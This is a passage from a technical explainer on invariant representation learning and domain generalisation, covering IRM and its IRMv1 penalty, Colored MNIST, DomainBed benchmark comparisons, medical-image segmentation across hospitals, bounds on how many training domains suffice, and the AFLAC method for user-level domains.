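Two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and X₁ only 0.09 and 0.05. Ordinary training relies heavily on X₂ because X₂ predicts Y more accurately in both domains, and it fails badly if X₂ takes an arbitrary large value in a new domain. IRM keeps only X₁, because regression on X₁ alone is the only option that gives the same coefficient in both domains. Marginal matching would reject X₁ because its variance differs between the domains.

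IRM also rules out the bad encoder in the mail example if both users have labelled their mail. "Mentions building work" always means good mail for A and spam for B, so no single predictor is best for both.

IRM and conditional invariance are different requirements, and a representation generally can't meet both when base rates are unequal and features are imperfect. Suppose 60% of user A's mail and 20% of user B's is spam, and a feature is on for 80% of spam and 10% of good mail for both users. The feature has conditional invariance, but it fails IRM's requirement because a message with the feature on is spam 92% of the time for A and 67% of the time for B. Now suppose a different feature is on for 50% of A's mail and 20% of B's. For both users, 80% of messages with this feature on are spam, as are 10% of messages with it off. This feature meets IRM's requirement but lacks conditional invariance,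 because it is on for 89% of A's spam and 67% of B's.

Luo and Ren nevertheless conclude that conditional invariance is necessary for IRM. Their theorem assumes that label distributions differ across domains at least as much as feature distributions do, which is false in the second case. Conditional invariance suits label shift, and IRM suits covariate shift. A designer with labelled data from several users can check whether the distribution of features given the label is more stable across users than the distribution of the label given the features.

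### The practical penalty

The IRM objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

sum over domains of R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies it. The derivative measures whether making all predictions in a domain slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss there. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any of them.

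A simplified problem from Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, makes the penalty concrete. The label Y is +1 or −1. One input, the "shape", agrees with it 75% of the time in every domain. The other, the "colour", agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. Under squared loss (half the squared difference), ordinary training produces these predictions:

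| | Colour +1 | Colour −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape +1 | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Shape −1 | 0.31 | −0.89 |

The sign of the ordinary predictor's output always follows the colour. Its derivative is −0.042 in the first domain, where larger predictions would reduce the loss, and +0.042 in the second, where smaller ones would. The invariant predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the shape, and its derivative is zero in both domains, but its total training loss is 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary predictor. Since the ordinary predictor's squared derivatives add up to only 0.0036, λ has to exceed about 87 for the invariant predictor to have the lower penalised objective.

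Invariance helps when the relation between colour and label reverses. In a test domain where the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the ordinary predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985. The invariant predictor's loss is 0.375, the same as in training.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the image version of this problem and the best-known test of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A model that classifies shapes perfectly can therefore reach only 75% accuracy. The researchers coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the design, gives the sizes as 30,000 images for each training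 domain and 10,000 for the test domain.

A model that uses only colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, reached over 70% in training and over 60% in the test with IRMv1, close to the originally published figures. This large improvement in test accuracy took many settings and training tricks, and the result varied with the random seed. If the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output and stayed at 50%.

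The original comparison also used information that a designer wouldn't have. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings using accuracy in the test domain as well as in training. When Kamath and colleagues ran 100 random settings of each method with squared loss, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But a designer who picked the model with the best training objective would have chosen one with a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

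Small changes to the task can remove IRM's benefit. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a variant with two colours for each label. It trained IRM first on four domains, each with one fixed colour per label, and then on two domains that mixed the colours 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, although a model given only greyscale images performed perfectly.

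### Why the penalty can select the wrong predictor

Some of these failures come from the penalty itself. Kamath and colleagues changed the simplified problem so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. Shape now predicts the label better than colour does, so the task should be easier. The table gives each predictor's loss, where "linear IRM" is the predictor that results from making IRMv1's λ infinite.

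| Colour agrees with label | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Linear IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM relies on the colour more than ordinary training does and has a higher loss in the test domain. The penalty does not detect this because it tests only whether the overall scale of the predictions is right. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, the average label is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other, so no single prediction is right for both. Linear IRM predicts 0.29, which is too low for either domain. When both inputs indicate +1, it predicts 0.96, which is slightly too high for both. These errors cancel across all inputs, so the derivative is zero in each domain.

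Adding training domains doesn't help if the colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each, because linear IRM still chooses the same predictor. Raising λ makes the result worse, since it moves the solution from ordinary training towards linear IRM. With real networks on the corresponding coloured digits, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts. The failure was clearer when the network processed colour and shape separately.

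Sampling noise causes a different failure. Exact IRM requires an exact match between domains, which finite samples almost never provide. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains in which linear IRM finds the right predictor and changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such noise better, but there is no known principled way to choose λ.

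Full IRM can also fail, even with unlimited data. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but how often the second one is informative varies by domain. If it is informative more often than the first in every training domain, IRM selects it. The predictor is nearly useless in a new domain where that feature is nearly always zero, so error rates can change across domains even when the rule is stable.

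The last weakness is that IRM compares domains only at feature values that occur in both. If two users never receive similar mail, an encoder that keeps every detail satisfies the constraint automatically. Kamath and colleagues describe a related result by Rosenfeld and co-authors, who constructed a near-optimal solution to IRMv1 that almost matches true IRM on the training domains but, far from those domains, does no better than ordinary training. Their construction uses domains that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them.

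Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. For an encoder that keeps r of d dimensions, the guarantee that its invariance extends to new domains requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training domains. With 200 inputs and 100 kept dimensions, that means more than 102 domains. Two were often enough in their experiments, and they leave the nonlinear case open. Kamath and colleagues show that some assumption about how domains vary is unavoidable. They construct a continuously varying family of domains in which even infinitely many training domains from one part of the range aren't enough to identify which predictors are invariant in the rest.

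### Combining both requirements

Matching only the features or only the predictors is not enough, so in *Learning Invariant Representations and Risks for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues penalise differences in both and use a few labels from the target domain. A discriminator measures the difference in features, as in DANN. To measure the difference in predictors, they train two networks on the same features and also tell one of them which domain each example comes from. If knowing the domain reduces the label loss, the relation between Z and the label differs between domains, and the training objective penalises the encoder.

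Together the two penalties correspond to an identity:

I(D; Y, Z) = I(D; Z) + I(D; Y | Z)

The left side is zero only if the joint distribution of features and labels is the same in both domains. Li and colleagues report significant improvements over methods that use only one of the penalties. Their method can't remove the problem of label shift, which they cite as a reason for it, because the identity implies that the left side is never smaller than I(D; Y). This is the information that the label alone gives about the domain, and it is 0.125 bits in the spam example. If training drives the first penalty to zero, the joint error is still at least 40%. Target labels help by correcting the predictor, and they could also supply the weights for label shift.

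### Causal features and a few target labels

IRM is based on the idea that causes are more stable than correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues show that if new domains can change anything except how the label depends on its direct causes, and can change the label's noise only within limits, the predictor with the best worst-case loss uses only those causes. But the worst case may be far from the domain the designer faces. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ordinary training often outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and that the invariant features may predict the label poorly.

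Their example task is to predict a disease score from two causes and two symptoms. In the target population, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, while the second symptom keeps the same relationship to the disease. The table shows the mean squared error in the target population for linear models trained on plentiful source data.

| Features used | Error in target | t = 1 | t = 3 |
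|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The purely causal model is safe at any t, but it is never the best of the three. Discarding a stable symptom doubles the error, and for small shifts even the unstable symptom is worth keeping. Suppose two source domains differ only in the first cause. IRM then gives the same model as ordinary training on all four features, because those domains contain no evidence that the first symptom can shift. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, keeps only the features common to every invariant set, which here leaves just the first cause. Its error is 2 + t², higher than that of any model in the table.

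Labelled target examples can be used to choose among the candidates. Kostin and colleagues' procedure trains one model on the source for each plausible set of features. It discards those too far from a model trained on the target labels alone, then repeatedly averages the remaining models and discards any too far from the average. For linear regression, they prove that the procedure's error is never much worse than that of a model trained on the target labels alone. If one candidate has low target error and beats the others by Δ, about log(number of candidates)/Δ labels are enough to benefit from it, beyond a minimum that depends on the number of features.

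They also prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit the better of two candidates with fewer than about 1/Δ labels, where Δ is the difference in their error. In the example, one candidate uses all four features and the other leaves out the unstable symptom. At t = 3, Δ is 0.83, so 1/Δ is about 1. At t = 1, Δ is 0.056, so 1/Δ is about 18. These figures leave out an unspecified constant, so only their ratio is meaningful. Causal knowledge saves the most labels when the shift is large. When the shift is small, the designer needs many more labels to identify the better model, but a wrong choice adds little error.

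## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training at new hospitals and other new sites?

On average, invariance methods don't beat ordinary training at new sites. When every method gets the same network, data and tuning effort, most invariance methods score within about a point of ordinary training on unseen domains, and more score below it than above it. The main evidence is DomainBed, a suite of image-recognition tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built it because papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and ways of tuning, so nobody could tell whether a new method scored higher because of its invariance penalty or something else.

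### Equal conditions for every method

Two of DomainBed's seven datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST, described in the previous section, and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are six angles of rotation. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are mostly styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Terra Incognita comes closest to the problem of a new site because it contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at different locations. None of the seven is medical, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

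The study compared fourteen methods, including ordinary training. It held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the others. For each method and test domain, the researchers trained 20 models, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate and the invariance weight λ. A fixed rule then picked one of the 20. Except on the MNIST datasets, every method started from the same ResNet-50, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes. The researchers ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

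They tried three rules for picking the model:

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the training domains, and tests each on the domain it missed. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
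- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. A designer couldn't do this in practice, so it serves only as a reference.

The table gives the average accuracy on held-out domains for ordinary training and the main invariance methods. DomainBed's version of CORAL matches the averages of the features as well as their covariances.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
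|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| DANN within each label | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules, but their own figures show one exception, CORAL, which is 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. They also report that no improvement was statistically significant. They recommend either ordinary training or CORAL, which had the highest average.

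An earlier version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), gives some idea of how much these averages can change. In that version, CORAL led by only 0.1 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. MMD averaged 66.8% under training-domain validation, 3.5 points higher than in the version a year later. About two-thirds of MMD's drop came from DomainNet, where its accuracy fell from 39.4% to 23.4% (with a standard error of 9.5 points in the later version). The code may have changed between versions, but a ranking that depends on one-point differences is clearly fragile.

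Most of DANN's and IRM's deficits also come from DomainNet. Across the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 70.9%, DANN 70.7% and IRM 70.6%. CORAL's lead is small but more consistent. It matches or beats ordinary training on all seven datasets under training-domain validation, which is stronger evidence than its average alone.

On the wildlife cameras, the choice of settings mattered more than the method. With training-domain validation, ordinary training scored 46.1%, DANN 46.7%, and CORAL and IRM 47.6% each. The standard errors were between 0.5 and 1.8 points, so these results are hard to tell apart. Picking models with labels from the test location raised ordinary training by about seven points, to 53.0%, a larger gain than any invariance penalty gave under training-domain validation. With the same test-location labels, CORAL reached 52.8%, and DANN and IRM about 50.5%.

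An invariance penalty could be harmful even if it ties with ordinary training in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods become ordinary training, or something close to it, at certain settings, such as when the penalty weight λ is near zero. If a large λ hurts accuracy on the validation data, the selection rule can pick a model trained with a small λ, which will score about the same as ordinary training. The average accuracies don't measure how much invariance the chosen models had.

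Results published before DomainBed need some caution for the same reason. RSC, which makes the network learn without the features it relies on most, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS. Under DomainBed's conditions it scored 85.2%, slightly below ordinary training at 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that a negative result applies only to the setting tested, and that a stronger implementation of some method might still beat ordinary training.

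### Choosing λ without target labels

Without labels from the new site, the designer has to choose λ without measuring accuracy there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this is a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model", because any rule for choosing settings assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete without such a rule.

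Training-domain validation assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones, but people use an invariance penalty because the domains differ. A spam filter that favours each training user's usual label also does well on validation mail from the same users. Training-domain validation will therefore tend to select a small λ, which keeps this shortcut, even if a larger λ would work better for a new user.

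Leave-one-domain-out validation is closer to the real task, because it tests each setting on a domain the model has not seen. It assumes that the training domains and the new one are all draws from the same population of domains. With three training hospitals, each trial model learns from only two, and the average depends on only three test results. In DomainBed, all fourteen methods did worse with this rule than with training-domain validation. For ordinary training, the difference was 3.4 points, and Colored MNIST accounted for 2.1 of them.

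Colored MNIST is the clearest case of a method whose benefit depends on the selection rule:

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 57.8% | 67.7% |

IRM beats ordinary training by ten points if the designer can use labels from the test domain, but by almost nothing with training-domain validation. With leave-one-domain-out validation, its lead is smaller than its standard error of 4.2 points.

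This happens because the dataset is designed so that colour predicts the label better than shape in two of the domains but is usually wrong in the third. When the third domain is used for testing, training-domain validation picks a model that relies on colour, which then scores 10% on the test. Leave-one-domain-out validation also picks such a model, because a colour rule learned in either training domain works well in the other.

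When the third domain is one of the training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation probably fails in another way. A model trained only on the first domain learns to predict from colour and scores about 10% in the third, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. Validation therefore selects settings that prevent learning. If this happened whenever the third domain was used for training, the accuracies on the three test domains would be 50%, 50% and 10%. These average 36.7%, which is what ordinary training scored.

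Some researchers choose λ on a separate collection of domains with labelled data, which works only if the same λ suits both problems. Others use the training loss, including its invariance penalty. Reverse validation, another way to choose λ, is available only in domain adaptation because it needs unlabelled data from the target.

Even test-domain validation doesn't give an upper limit on what a method could achieve. To restrict the use of test labels, DomainBed applies it only to the final state of each of the 20 models, which rules out early stopping. This might matter for DANN, whose target accuracy peaked early in training in Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments.

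### Larger networks, augmentation and newer methods

Some ordinary changes to training improved accuracy more than any invariance penalty did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated ordinary training on the five natural-image datasets with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and without augmentation (random changes to the training images).

| Network and training images | Average of five datasets | Terra Incognita |
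|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unchanged images | 57.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, unchanged images | 62.5% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 63.3% | 46.1% |

The larger network added about five points on average. Augmentation added less than one point on average but roughly five at new camera locations. Both networks had already trained on augmented ImageNet images, so augmentation probably helps more than the table shows. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network in new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet.

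Augmentation also produces invariance. The 2020 version of the paper describes it as removing features, since a network trained on images of the same animal in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. The designer chooses which changes should not matter, such as lighting or image orientation, whereas training against a discriminator makes the encoder remove whatever identifies the domain, including the base rate. Augmentation avoids the loss from unequal base rates as long as the changes don't alter the correct label, but it can't help with differences between sites that the designer didn't anticipate.

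Ben-David and colleagues' theory of domain adaptation doesn't fully explain why ordinary training does so well in new domains. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested the theory in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* and found that it doesn't tightly explain this accuracy, which is consistent with the theory giving only a loose upper bound on error.

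Newer methods rely more on pretrained networks. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a pretrained network's features on PACS before any further training. Pictures of the same kind of object were spread out, but those from the training styles and the unseen style were still connected to each other. Ordinary training on the training styles scattered the pictures so that many were hard to distinguish. Their method, DCCL, penalises the network for moving too far from its pretrained features and pulls together the features of examples that share a label, whichever domain they come from. The second part resembles conditional invariance.

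Wei and colleagues also explain why contrastive learning, a common alternative, can fail. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. In their artificial two-class example, a network can do this perfectly in the training domain while a classifier using its features gets every example in the new domain wrong. With alterations strong enough to connect the two domains, accuracy there rises from 0% to 100%. In practice, the designer has to guess which alterations will connect the domains.

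They report that DCCL beats the best earlier methods on five standard benchmarks without using domain labels. If this holds up, a method that includes a form of invariance can do better than ordinary training. But the result comes from the method's inventors, as the earlier published gains did, and the pretrained features may account for much of the improvement. The overall evidence on ordinary training has changed little. In its review of related work, *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, October 2026) cites a 2025 study by Teterwak and co-authors as further evidence that carefully tuned versions of ordinary training remain highly competitive with specialised methods.

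### Medical images from new sites

A diagnostic model trained at a large research hospital often does worse elsewhere, which Dwork and colleagues call the Harvard–Stanford problem. Some causes are technical, such as how specimens are collected or which batch of chemicals is used. Others are differences between patients, in diet, genes or exposure to pollution. A designer would usually want to remove the technical differences from the features, but the patient differences may be relevant to the diagnosis. A discriminator that identifies the hospital can use either, so training against it pushes the encoder to remove both.

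In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation of three-dimensional medical scans, where the model outlines an organ or other structure. They tested ordinary training and several domain generalisation methods on six kinds of shift. The Dice scores below measure the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. GIN+IPA is a strong form of augmentation that passes images through random filters and mixes the results. DSBN and MixStyle work on the statistics of the network's features.

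| What changes (dataset) | Ordinary training | GIN+IPA | DSBN | MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan (AMOS) | 57.4 | 66.5 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| MRI sequence (BraTS) | 38.9 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 40.7 |
| Type of scan (CoW) | 24.6 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| Disease (HVSMR) | 63.6 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
| Imaging phase (PanDG) | 25.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| Clinical site (Prostate) | 83.0 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 82.3 |

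For a new clinical site, the methods differ by less than two points, with standard errors of about 0.6 or 0.7. The choice of method matters much more when the type of scan or the imaging phase changes, and the strong augmentation did best there. The prostate result comes from only one dataset, and a change of site can be much more severe if the new hospital also uses different equipment. Still, the result is consistent with DomainBed's finding that ordinary training is a strong baseline when the sites are fairly similar.

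Diaz and colleagues then tested invariant features directly. They used anatomix, a network trained on synthetic scans to produce features that stay nearly the same when the scanner or imaging protocol changes. A segmentation model trained on these features did no better than one trained on the raw images with heavy augmentation.

Their explanation is that a stable feature may leave out useful information. Write X_s for the stable features, whose relation to the label is the same at every hospital, and X_u for the original image, whose relation to the label varies. If the image contains any information about the label that the stable features lack, then at every hospital e

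H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the features. The best possible model with both inputs therefore beats the best possible model with stable features alone, whichever hospital it serves.

This does limit how accurate a model using only invariant features can be, but it doesn't prove that a model trained at one hospital can exceed that limit at another. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a stable feature agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time everywhere. A second feature depends on the scanner and agrees 90% of the time at hospital A but only 10% at hospital B. The best model for A follows the second feature and the best model for B does the opposite, so each is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the stable feature alone. But the model from A would be right only 10% of the time at B. The designer would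 need some information about B to benefit from the second feature there.

Simply giving a model both inputs doesn't work well, according to Diaz and colleagues, because it learns to rely on the image and ignore the stable features. Their method, MaskGen, hides a random selection of the inputs at each training step. In the simplified version that they analyse, training either shows both inputs or hides one of them completely, and the loss is a weighted average:

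loss = π₁ × loss with both + π₂ × loss with the image only + π₃ × loss with stable features only

They prove, under several conditions, that training can't converge to a model that ignores the stable features if π₃ is above zero, because such a model would have nothing to base its predictions on when the image is hidden.

The proof guarantees less about what the model does when it can see both features. In the example above, when the two features disagree at hospital A, the scanner-dependent one is right more often. Training there would therefore lead the model to follow that feature, even if it had also learned to use the stable one alone. At hospital B, with both features visible, the model would then be wrong 90% of the time. But Diaz and colleagues report strong gains for MaskGen across their tests, so masking seems to help more in practice than the theorem guarantees. Real scans probably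 have less extreme reversals than this example.

MaskGen also trains its segmentation model without the domain labels that adversarial training needs, because its invariance comes from the synthetic scans used to train anatomix. Diaz and colleagues note that these labels are rare in medical datasets. Even knowing which hospital a scan came from may not be enough to label its domain, if the hospital has several scanners or changed its protocol partway through data collection.

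### How many hospitals are enough?

Suppose we test one model, fixed in advance, at n hospitals drawn at random from some population, and it is accurate enough at all of them. If it would fail at a share γ of the population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − γ)ⁿ. With n = 29 and γ = 10%, that chance is just under 5%, so 29 successes give 95% confidence that the model fails at fewer than 10% of hospitals. Three successes would let us rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates of about 63% or more. Most of DomainBed's datasets have between three and five training domains.

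Choosing a model after seeing the data requires more hospitals, because with enough candidates, one may succeed at every training hospital by luck. With 1,000 candidates, the same guarantee takes 94 hospitals instead of 29. Neural networks offer an unlimited number of candidates, so we need a measure of their flexibility other than a count.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, propose a measure called the domain shattering dimension. It depends on a maximum acceptable error, τ, and a margin, α. If τ is 30% and α is 10%, a group of hospitals is shattered when, for every way of dividing it in two, some candidate model has an error below 20% at every hospital in the first part and above 30% at every hospital in the second. The dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that the candidates can shatter. Within such a group, we can't infer from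 a model's success at some hospitals whether it will succeed at the others.

Their main result concerns a training method that chooses the model whose worst error at any training hospital is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training hospitals,

share of hospitals where the error exceeds τ ≤ C × (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

where C is a constant that they don't specify. The result assumes that some candidate does well at every hospital in the population, with an error somewhat below τ − α, and that each training hospital supplies enough labelled data to estimate errors accurately. It doesn't assume that the hospitals resemble one another in any other way.

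The number of hospitals has to grow roughly in proportion to d and to how rare the designer wants failures to be. The log² n factor slows the improvement, so with d fixed, going from 100 to 1,000 hospitals reduces the main term by a factor of about 4.4 instead of 10. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, apart from such logarithmic factors, no method can have a much better guarantee in general.

Because the constant is unknown, nobody can use the bound to calculate how many sites a hospital network needs. The value of d is also hard to find. It is at most a constant times log(1/α) times the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. For a neural network with millions of weights, this limit could be larger than the number of hospitals in the world. But d can be far smaller if the hospitals are alike. It is 1 if they are all close to each other under a version of the divergence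 that Ben-David and colleagues introduced.

Invariance could reduce the number of training hospitals needed if an encoder made all hospitals look similar and still allowed one accurate model. But the encoder can only match the hospitals it trains on. Dwork and colleagues note that Deng and colleagues' adversarial method has a guarantee for unseen domains only when every possible domain is close to one of the training domains.

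The training method in the theorem also differs from ordinary training, which minimises the average error. Suppose one model has an error of 30% at every hospital, and another has no errors at half of them and 50% at the rest. Ordinary training favours the second, because its average error is 25%, although it is no better than guessing at half of the hospitals. DomainBed includes a related method, Group DRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors. Its average accuracy was 64.8% under training-domain validation, against 66.6% for ordinary training. But such a method is meant to avoid very poor results at particular sites, and an average over test domains can't show whether it did.

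Dwork and colleagues' 2026 paper begins with the case in which the training hospitals are identical and the new one is very different, so no amount of data from the training hospitals is enough. They therefore ask for a weaker guarantee. They rule out candidate models whose errors are too high at any training hospital, and the chosen model must do almost as well at the new hospital as the worst remaining candidate. If the remaining candidates disagree about the new hospital's patients, the guarantee may be very weak, which is appropriate because the data give no reason to prefer one of them.

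Under this standard, the total number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of training hospitals multiplied by the VC dimension. It falls sharply if candidates may fail at a small share of the training hospitals. With 1,000 hospitals and an allowance of 1%, it drops by a factor of about ten, ignoring logarithms, and adding more hospitals does not raise it. The allowance saves only labelled examples, so when the hospitals are a random sample, the number of hospitals needed still grows with the domain shattering dimension.

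*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a bound on the number of examples needed from each domain, such as a hospital. That number falls as the number of domains grows, but never below a fixed minimum. The paper is theoretical, so it is weak evidence about real hospitals.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, labelled examples from the target site, such as a new hospital, don't reduce the number of source examples needed until there are enough of them to train a model without any source data. Their worst case is the most difficult set of candidate models. A designer who has already narrowed the choice to a few models can need far fewer labels, as in Kostin and colleagues' procedure.

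## What happens when each domain is a user?

When each domain is a user, invariance training has usually raised or lowered average accuracy on new users by no more than a few points. Its effect on individual users can be much larger. In one recent study of muscle signals, accuracy for the worst-served user rose by 12 points on one dataset and fell by 14 on another.

Base rates can differ far more between users than between hospitals, because a hospital's average over many patients while a user's reflect one person's habits. Some people never do things that others do every day. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) studies this problem using WISDM, a set of phone accelerometer recordings from 36 people. The task is to recognise whether a person is walking, jogging, going upstairs, going downstairs, sitting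 or standing. Some unathletic participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and others took part before the organisers had added some of the activities. In both cases the activity is evidence about who the user is, so features that reveal jogging also help a discriminator rule out every user with no recorded jogging.

### How much invariance costs no accuracy?

Let D be the user, and let H(D) be the uncertainty about who the user is, in bits. H(D | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity Y. The difference is the information that the activity gives about the user:

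I(D; Y) = H(D) − H(D | Y)

Under perfect invariance, the features Z give no information about the user, so H(D | Z) = H(D). Accuracy is at its best when Z leaves no more uncertainty about the activity than the raw recording X does, so H(Y | Z) = H(Y | X). Akuzawa and colleagues prove that no encoder can achieve both if

I(D; Y) > H(Y | X)

The proof needs one chain of inequalities, which holds for every encoder:

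H(D | Z) ≤ H(D, Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) + H(D | Y, Z) ≤ H(Y | Z) + H(D | Y)

The first inequality holds because we are at least as uncertain about the user and the activity together as about the user alone. The second holds because learning Z as well as Y can't increase our uncertainty about the user. With perfect invariance the left side is H(D), and with the best accuracy the right side is H(Y | X) + H(D | Y). Rearranging gives I(D; Y) ≤ H(Y | X), which contradicts the condition.

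If the recording determines the activity exactly, H(Y | X) is zero, and any dependence between user and activity creates the conflict. The same chain then reduces to H(D | Z) ≤ H(D | Y), which limits how invariant the representation can be without losing accuracy. An encoder that outputs only the activity reaches this limit.

Suppose user A jogs in half of her recordings and walks in the other half, user B only walks, and each supplies the same number of recordings. H(D) is then 1 bit. A quarter of all recordings show jogging, and these must be A's. The rest show walking, and each has a one-third chance of being A's, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the user. H(D | Y) is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, and I(D; Y) is 0.31 bits. An encoder that allows perfect activity recognition must keep at least 0.31 bits of information about the user. If it removes them, the joint error is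 at least 50% by the base-rate bound.

The conflict can also occur when the theorem's condition is false. In the earlier spam example, the two users had spam rates of 60% and 20%, and a single feature was on for 80% of spam and 10% of good mail. I(D; Y) is 0.125 bits and H(Y | X) is about 0.58 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if that feature is the only input, only a constant encoder is invariant, and it loses all the information about spam. Full invariance can therefore be harmful even when labels are noisy. Akuzawa and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows the true value of H(Y | X) in practice.

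### Training towards the limit

Akuzawa and colleagues designed a method called AFLAC, for adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint, to stop at H(D | Y). Its discriminator trains as in DANN and outputs a probability q(D | Z) for each user. The encoder, however, no longer tries to make the discriminator's loss as large as possible. It minimises

label loss + λ × KL(p(D | Y) ‖ q(D | Z))

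where p(D | Y) is each user's share of the training recordings with that label. The designer can get these shares by counting. The encoder and the discriminator take turns updating.

In the example, the target for a jogging recording is a 100% probability of user A, so the encoder is not penalised when jogging identifies the user as A. The target for a walking recording is one-third A and two-thirds B. If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to A for a walking recording, the KL term is 0.93 (with natural logarithms), and it falls to zero when that probability falls to one-third.

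When labels are noise-free, an encoder that reaches this target while keeping all the label information is conditionally invariant. AFLAC is therefore another way to achieve the goal of CIDDG, the method with separate discriminators described earlier, but it needs only one discriminator.

### Results on motion and speech

To measure how much the changed target matters, Akuzawa and colleagues trained a control version of AFLAC that replaces p(D | Y) with p(D). The control's target is each user's share of all recordings, regardless of activity, which amounts to full invariance.

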